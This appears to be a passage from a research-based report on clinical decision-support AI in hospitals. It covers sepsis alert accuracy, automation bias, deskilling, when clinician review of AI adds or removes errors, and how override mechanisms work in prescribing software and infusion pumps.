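How much harm a binding protocol does depends partly on how often the alert is wrong. The best-known figures come from University of Michigan researchers' evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, published in 2021. Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the National Nurses United magazine, reports that Beebe's alerts also came from an Epic record system, but the Michigan results do not show how accurate those alerts were at UC Davis.

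The researchers examined about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, as 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stayed silent, was 83%. For 1,000 typical patients, the arithmetic runs as follows:

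- Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so 66 patients have it and 934 do not.
- The model flags 33% of the 66, which is 22 patients, and misses the other 44.
- It wrongly flags 17% of the 934, which is 159 patients.
- Staff therefore receive alerts for 181 patients, of whom 22, or 12%, have sepsis.

Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 14 to one, so even with a specificity of 83%, most alerts are false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case.

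Clinicians had already given most of the 22 correctly flagged patients antibiotics in time. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about five in every 1,000. It therefore flagged nearly 40 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have speeded up. Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's favour, saying staff might otherwise have missed them. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on what the protocol requires. Quickly assessing 40 patients may be reasonable to catch one untreated case of sepsis, but giving them all fluids and antibiotics would be much harder to justify.

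Epic also objected to the threshold. In a statement that Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give ward nurses and doctors fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more than the 44 cases in the example. Michigan's own hospital used the lower threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended.

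### The second version and evidence of benefit

These results are for the first version of the model, which some hospitals still run. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

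The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. The table gives two sites' results as patients per 1,000.

| Per 1,000 patients | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, Oregon, 2023–25 |
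|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 64 |
| Correctly flagged | 22 | 25 | 38 |
| Missed | 44 | 16 | 26 |
| False alarms | 159 | about 163 | about 112 |
| Share of alerts correct | 12% | 13% | 26% |

The first column is only roughly comparable with the others because the two evaluations defined sepsis differently. The later one also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, since the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Even so, version 2 detected a larger share of the cases it could score, but most of its alerts were still false.

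*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, run silently so that its scores could not influence treatment. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11.4% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

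Evaluations of other systems have found benefits. UC San Diego's *AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis* reports a 17% reduction in deaths after the university's emergency departments introduced their own model, which sends its warning to the patient's nurse. In London, NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* credits an alert with a 14% relative fall in hospital deaths among flagged patients, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. An American Medical Association article describes research at Johns Hopkins on a system called TREWS. Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when staff confirmed the system's alert within three hours. The alert may not explain the whole difference, because patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly may differ from the rest in ways that statistical adjustment does not remove.

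Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of a different kind of tool, CONCERN, which infers a patient's risk from how often nurses check on them and what they write. Notes such as "seems off" raise the score. The trial found lower mortality and less sepsis, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a CONCERN alert prompts nurses to work out for themselves what is happening, so a warning system can be useful without a prescribed response.

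### Settings, targets, staffing and purchasing

Each hospital chooses the threshold for Epic's sepsis model, and its administrators can see the formula. Nurses on the ward may be able to do neither, and to them the locked scores that Advisory Board reported may look like something the vendor has set. Copying another hospital's settings is risky. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a score of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, but the equivalent score at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37.

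Vendors decide some of what staff can change. At Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, nurses told Hwang that their old system for rating how much care patients needed let them add reasons for a higher rating. They found its replacement, Clairvia, much less transparent. After they threatened to picket, managers restored the nurses' authority without waiting for the vendor to redesign the product. They issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours.

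Compliance targets give managers a reason to enforce protocols strictly. The US government judges hospitals partly on their sepsis care, using a measure called SEP-1. Such a measure counts patients with sepsis who went without a required step but not patients without sepsis who had needless blood tests, so hospitals have more reason to worry about omissions. AI now also helps check compliance. UC San Diego Health (2026) says its software quickly assesses care against the national sepsis measures, so that it can guide staff while the case is fresh, and that compliance has improved. Better compliance benefits patients only to the extent that the required steps suit them.

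Short staffing makes alerts more attractive to managers and harder for nurses to question. One emergency consultant told Lazzarino and colleagues that he could not personally watch 60 patients and relied on the electronic system to show where the danger was. But Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse who complained of false alerts, told Hwang that following them up could take him close to an hour, because he had to call the attending doctor and both had to write a report. If each false alarm in the Michigan example took only 15 minutes, the false alarms for 1,000 patients would take about 40 hours. That leaves a short-staffed ward less time to judge whether the next alert makes sense.

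Hospitals also buy tools and write protocols without asking the people who will use them. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that this "happens all the time", and that he first staffed his own team with doctors and no nurses. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that a nurse who specialises in computer systems may not be the clinical expert, so a hospital redesigning its emergency department also needs to involve a triage nurse. Someone who regularly treats dialysis patients might have spotted the danger in a standard dose of fluids before Hart had to. Goettl is nonetheless enthusiastic about models that connect small changes in vital signs with a patient's history.

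### The case for binding protocols

A protocol that staff must follow has advantages. Sepsis can kill quickly, and Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If every nurse had to settle her doubts before acting, some patients would wait too long. A common rule also makes treatment depend less on who is on duty, and it gives a junior nurse a clear reason to wake a senior doctor. Experienced staff miss cases too, as the 183 patients at Michigan show.

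The most direct evidence for a compulsory response comes from a study by Nahass and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026). An AI alert automatically called the hospital's rapid response team, without a nurse deciding whether to call. The team received more calls, and fewer inpatients died. The study found an association, so something else may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

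That alert made an assessment compulsory, but the team that arrived decided on the treatment. In Hart's case, the protocol itself called for a treatment that could have harmed the patient. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for tasks that bring a skilled person to the bedside, and weaker for tasks that are hard to undo. Beebe's blood test falls between the two, since it carries a small risk and can reveal an infection nobody suspected.

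Hospitals can also have a person assess an alert before the protocol starts. The Colorado Sun (2023) reported that UCHealth in Colorado began sending sepsis alerts to intensive care nurses at a remote centre, where each nurse watches up to 500 patients and can check the chart when an alert sounds. This spares bedside staff some interruptions, but the remote nurse may not know about a catheter that is missing from the record.

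Another design leaves the first check to the bedside nurse. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where an automated alert prompted the nurse to complete a short screen, and the team met only if the score was high. In two groups of patients, 1,820 alerts led to 1,035 completed screens, and nurses were concerned enough to call the team after 52 of them. The screen prevented many unnecessary meetings, but nurses left more than two-fifths of the screens unfinished. Before copying the design, a hospital would need to know how many of the children nurses screened out turned out to have sepsis.

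## When human review catches AI errors and when it fails

A clinician who is free to reject an AI output may still accept a wrong one. She may trust the software too much, have no time to check, be unable to see what the output is based on, or be out of practice at doing the task herself. Each of these undermines the ability condition for control. She may also reject a correct output, so when the system is accurate, reviewers can introduce more errors than they remove.

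### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment that shows how strong automation bias can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

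| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how they would have rated the same images without suggestions, and some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been difficult. A product in clinical use should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

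Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

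Warnings about individual cases may help doctors catch AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score covers all six cases, so part of the gain may have come from doctors accepting good advice more readily.

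Physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to record a provisional diagnosis before the software shows its own, though this takes extra time.

### Too little time to check

The evidence on time is weaker and consists largely of argument and staff accounts, such as those of the Kaiser nurses. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that human review of medical AI often amounts to "symbolic reassurance", partly because reviewers are rushed. In a randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer over them, which suggests that using AI well takes time. A hospital that buys such a tool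 to shorten appointments may lose some of the benefit.

A reviewer needs more time when the output is harder to check. If software marks a suspected bleed on a scan, a radiologist can look at that spot. But if it recommends discharge after processing hundreds of notes, checking may take as long as making the decision from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

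As with sepsis alerts, refusing an output can take more work than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. She can accept the flag and order a biopsy. To override it, she has to reassure the patient, document her reasons, and risk liability if the tool is right. A busy doctor has good reason to order the biopsy even if she thinks the tool is wrong.

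### Outputs whose basis is hidden

Some systems give a recommendation without showing which data produced it. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) discuss software that assesses whether a patient is fit to go home. It may recommend discharge with home physiotherapy for someone who cannot walk on level ground, without any data showing that the patient lives up several flights of stairs. A clinician who cannot see which data the software used does not know that this information is missing. They argue that if nobody could assess the basis of a recommendation in a reasonable time, the software is replacing the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as decision support.

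Explanations from AI software have not reliably protected doctors from its bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays saw the AI's result and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

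Citations can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

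The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors who thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. Still, the citations appear to have led some doctors to abandon a correct answer, even though they were looking directly at the evidence.

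### Loss of skill

Doctors who regularly use software for a task may become worse at doing it unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected polyps on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

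Before the change, the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 after Poland suspended a national screening programme and freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that people who averaged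 over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Another result in the paper supports Osmani's caution. With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload might explain this lower rate, but loss of unaided skill does not obviously explain it. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suggesting that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit because the comparison group is doctors whose unaided performance has already declined.

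A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
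|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time the researchers tested them for lasting effects, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the effect seen in Poland may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, which suggests that doctors may wait for its markings. Even a temporary habit would matter in a sudden outage, because the doctors taking over would have been using AI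 until then.

Hospitals can guard against this without giving up the software. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and monitoring performance separately with and without it. They argue that a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps may put more effort into inspecting the whole bowel, so some loss of practice could be a reasonable trade-off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

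### When reviewers make results worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields, comparing each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did significantly worse, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works. This result runs against the common expectation that a doctor working with AI will do better than either would alone. Combinations did better when humans alone outperformed the AI than when the AI outperformed them.

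*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. Clinicians working with AI usually did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, and they rarely outperformed both. They benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI output together, which seems to conflict with the advice to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. Both the finding and the advice could be correct, since deferring to a system that is usually right raises average accuracy but makes the system's errors harder to catch.

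Randomised trials of language models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped doctors whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors using it did not perform clearly better than the AI alone.

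One explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In the dermatology experiment, there were 171 decisions in which the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of them the doctor still did not switch to the right answer. Aversion is only one possible reason, since some doctors may have had reasonable but mistaken objections.

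In a *JAMA* essay covered by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having humans correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in its adoption. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI.

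AI can diagnose difficult cases much more accurately than doctors. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites a test of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator on 56 difficult cases with a budget of $8,000. The system reached the correct diagnosis roughly four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the test probably understates what they can do in practice. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed.

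These results compare AI with doctors working without it, so they do not measure what happens when doctors review the system's answers. But they suggest that a doctor who would correctly diagnose fewer than one in five of the cases alone will often have no better answer when the system is wrong.

Some studies have found that human input can make AI diagnoses more accurate. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes research in which clinicians and language models were more accurate when their diagnoses were combined than either was alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Pooling two opinions may work better than asking one party to approve the other's, because each can supply possibilities the other missed.

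### How accurate the AI has to be before review does harm

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct.
- *r* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse.

Review removes errors at a rate of *e* × *c* and adds them at a rate of (1 − *e*) × *r*. It therefore reduces the total only if

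*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors and reverse 3% of correct outputs. The first two columns of figures show what happens when the AI is wrong 10% and 4% of the time. The last column applies the same calculation to the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, scaled up from 736 decisions.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 4% of the time | Dermatology experiment |
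|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 100 | 40 | 125 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 40 | 16 | 42 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers reverse | 27 | about 29 | 91 |
| Errors after review | 87 | about 53 | 174 |

Reviewers who correct 40% of a system's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct answers would reduce errors from 100 to 87 per 1,000 cases with a less accurate system, but raise them from 40 to about 53 with a more accurate one. Review makes no net difference when the system's error rate is *e* = *r* / (*r* + *c*), where *r* is the share of correct answers wrongly changed and *c* is the share of errors corrected. Here that rate is 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%. Below it, patients would on average get more correct answers without review.

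In the dermatology experiment, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so *c* was 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *r* was 10%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, while the doctors scored 82.6% after seeing its answers. With reviewers like these, the AI would have to be wrong about 24% of the time for review to correct as many errors as it added. In most of the 67 cases, doctors kept a wrong answer of their own, which is a little different from reversing an output that was about to take effect.

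The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but in medicine they seldom are. If the AI's mistakes are missed cancers and the reviewers' mistakes are unnecessary biopsies, review may be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors. With the 4% system, review would still be justified if each AI error did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong reversal. If wrong reversals did more harm than AI errors, review would be worthwhile only if the AI were less accurate than the break-even point.

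The values of *c* and *r* can also change. Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly learned, and reviewers who almost never see an error may stop looking for one, so *c* may fall as a system improves. Growing trust could also reduce *r*. A hospital would therefore have to measure both again after a major upgrade, using its own override logs.

A hospital can also choose which outputs to review. Suppose the 4% system flags 200 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 30 of its 40 errors are among them. Reviewers who check only those 200 would correct 12 errors and wrongly reverse about five correct outputs, leaving about 33 errors, fewer than if they reviewed everything or nothing. This works only if errors are much more common among the flagged outputs than among the rest. With 200 outputs chosen at random, reviewers would correct about three errors and introduce about six. LaRocco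 and colleagues' proposal that prescribing agents refer cases to a clinician when their confidence is low depends on the same condition.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these comparisons use written cases. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Written cases leave out much of the work done on a ward, because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and put them into words.

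A patient in the room can also change the right answer. She may be too confused to give a reliable history, or may mention a symptom only when the doctor is about to leave. Adam Hart refused to give a large dose of fluid because he saw a dialysis catheter, which a review of the computer record alone might not have revealed. Reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they know something the AI does not. An experiment that gives the reviewer and the AI the same text removes this advantage, so it may underestimate *c* for a clinician at the bedside, though it may be a fair test for a remote reviewer who sees only the record.

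Ordinary working conditions could also make reviewers worse at catching AI errors than they appear in tests. A doctor who volunteers for an experiment can concentrate on one case and may expect some of the advice to be wrong, while on a busy ward she is interrupted and has other patients waiting. Tests that use written cases cannot show whether these disadvantages outweigh the benefit of seeing the patient.

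Accuracy on difficult diagnoses is also a poor guide to performance in everyday care, most of which does not involve a diagnostic puzzle. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people using AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that studies of these tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also note that in a few recent studies doctors matched or outperformed AI, including in diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and cases with atypical features.

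### Whether to keep a clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon argues in *The BMJ* that the clinician in the loop is a flawed safeguard. US and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. That policy assumes that clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention can reliably detect a complex system's errors. In Toro-Tobon's view, it shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

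The experiments support the first part of this argument. Reviewers who catch between a fifth and a half of errors, as the radiologists did, cannot be the main protection for patients. A developer that knows its product makes dangerous mistakes should correct them before selling it, and a hospital should test the product on its own patients. This does not justify abolishing review, because even a reviewer who misses 60% of errors improves the results of a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

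The other conclusion is that human judgement should stay because care involves more than accuracy. Janhonen and colleagues argue this on grounds of context, values and responsibility. The argument from context is partly about error rates. Clinicians know facts that the software lacks, such as whether a patient has stairs at home, so they can catch mistakes that depend on those facts. This advantage would shrink if the software had the same information, for example from patients' answers to questions about their homes.

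The argument from values does not depend on how often the AI is wrong. The best treatment depends on what the patient wants, so two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments if one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to stay at home. Janhonen and colleagues stress that the decision belongs to the patient. An AI system could also ask about preferences, but a patient may want to discuss the choice with a person who will still be there after the decision.

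Accountability is a weaker reason for routine review than it seems. Patients need someone accountable for their care, but by Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, a clinician who has no realistic chance of noticing an error is not morally responsible for missing it. Adding her signature gives the patient somebody to blame without making the treatment safer. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports a commentary whose four conditions for effective oversight largely match the conditions for control: knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. If a hospital cannot provide these, its managers should answer for the decision to rely on the AI.

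Checking an AI's output and deciding what to do about it are separate jobs, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A hospital might stop asking doctors to recheck every reading by a highly accurate imaging tool but still have a doctor discuss the result with the patient before treatment. That doctor would need the power to order a second reading if the result did not fit the patient.

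## How override works in decision-support software

A clinician who disagrees with an alert or score has to act through the software, so its design affects whether her disagreement changes the patient's care.

### From disagreement to a changed order

An output has to reach someone who can act on it in time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alerts that failed to do this. One alert, intended for staff admitting patients to hospital, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment when the patient's problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, but gave them no way to do so from the alert. Staff who close such alerts may have no view on whether the content is right.

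Prescribing software usually logs an override when a doctor closes a warning and keeps the order, even if the doctor agrees with the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%), so in about 60% of overrides doctors kept the drug but said they would follow the alert's advice. Clinicians may also comply with an alert they disagree with. Melissa Beebe thought her patient's sepsis alert was wrong but drew his blood anyway, which a log would record as acceptance.

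Some systems require a reason for overriding an alert. The reason can help a later reviewer tell a considered override from a reflexive one, but requiring it seldom stops the order. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 for breaking its rules. When doctors gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, it went ahead 97% of the time.

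The software may also alert a colleague. In Shanghai, if a pharmacist was online, the system sent her some of the doctors' explanations for review, but it issued the prescription if she did not respond within 30 seconds. The limit expired in 295 of 1,384 cases. When pharmacists objected, doctors could still insist by giving a reason. They rejected the objection in 60 of 220 cases, and all but two of those prescriptions went ahead. This arrangement gives doctors a second opinion and leaves them in control, but 30 seconds is too short for a pharmacist to check anything complicated.

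### When a refusal stays on one screen

An override also has to cancel whatever the output has already triggered. Suppose software scores each patient's risk of getting worse overnight and gives a low score to a man recovering from bowel surgery. His nurse thinks he looks ill, clicks "disagree" and types her reasons, but three other programs have already copied the score.

| Program | What the low score led to | What the nurse's refusal should do |
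|---|---|---|
| Task list | Checks every eight hours | Restore checks every four hours |
| Staffing | One nurse fewer on the night shift | Recalculate from the nurse's assessment |
| Bed management | Discharge at 11 the next morning | Remove the date and tell the bed manager |

In an invented example, a clinician refuses the software's recommendation, but the software stores her refusal only as a comment. Nobody is due to check the patient at 2 a.m., the ward is still a nurse short, and the bed manager has still promised his bed to someone else. Cathy Kennedy complains of a similar problem at Kaiser, where she says acuity scores determine staffing.

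The score can stay locked if the hospital sets the other programs to use the nurse's assessment. If managers set the night's staffing at 3 p.m. and the nurse disagrees at 5 p.m., someone also needs the authority to call in another nurse.

Brown and Yamoah suggest that hospitals ask, before buying an autonomous system, whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect without human review. A hospital could ask the same about every program that receives a score. It could then enter a refusal for a dummy patient and check what happens to the tasks, staffing and discharge date.

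### Five designs

Override designs differ in how much effort a refusal takes and in what happens if the clinician does nothing.

| Design | How she refuses | If she does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Carries on working | The output has no effect | She may not notice it |
| Interruptive alert | Closes it | Her work stays on hold | She closes it without reading |
| Soft stop | Enters a reason | The order waits | She picks any reason to get past |
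| Hard stop | Gets a second person to agree | The order stays blocked | Nobody is available and treatment is late |
| Action unless vetoed | Cancels it before a deadline | The action goes ahead | She does not see it in time |

The terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" are not used consistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "soft stop" for an alert that a prescriber can close without making a decision, and "hard stop" for one that only requires a response. In Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing*, "hard stop" means an automatic end date. Antibiotic orders at an Australian health service ended after five days by default, to make doctors review them. In the table's terms, ending the order is an action that goes ahead unless vetoed, so a patient who needs a longer course depends on someone noticing.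 A hospital should therefore ask a supplier what each button does and what happens if nobody presses it.

Tang and colleagues compared three levels of prescription alert within one hospital. Doctors could ignore a reminder, and the system stopped only 1% of prescriptions at that level. A warning required doctors to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 54% of prescriptions at that level did not go ahead. At the mandatory level, doctors had to revise the prescription, and 97% did not go ahead.

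Firmer designs clearly change more orders, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of firmness if the hospital reserved the mandatory level for the most obvious mistakes. It also does not show how many of the changes were good for patients. Doctors accepted 68% of alerts about dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of alerts that the drug had no accepted use in the patient's case. They may have been right to override many of the latter, since a specialist may have good grounds for a use that the rules omit.

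Alerts may not always need to interrupt the clinician. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 84% of them, including all four that used only passive (non-interrupting) alerts. But no randomised trial had tested passive alerts, and most of the 69 studies fell short of the review's quality criteria.

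### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, provide large amounts of override data. When a nurse programs a dose, the pump compares it with limits in a drug library that the hospital maintains. The nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose. A hard limit requires the nurse to change the dose or stop using the library, which puts the pump in a basic mode without dose limits.

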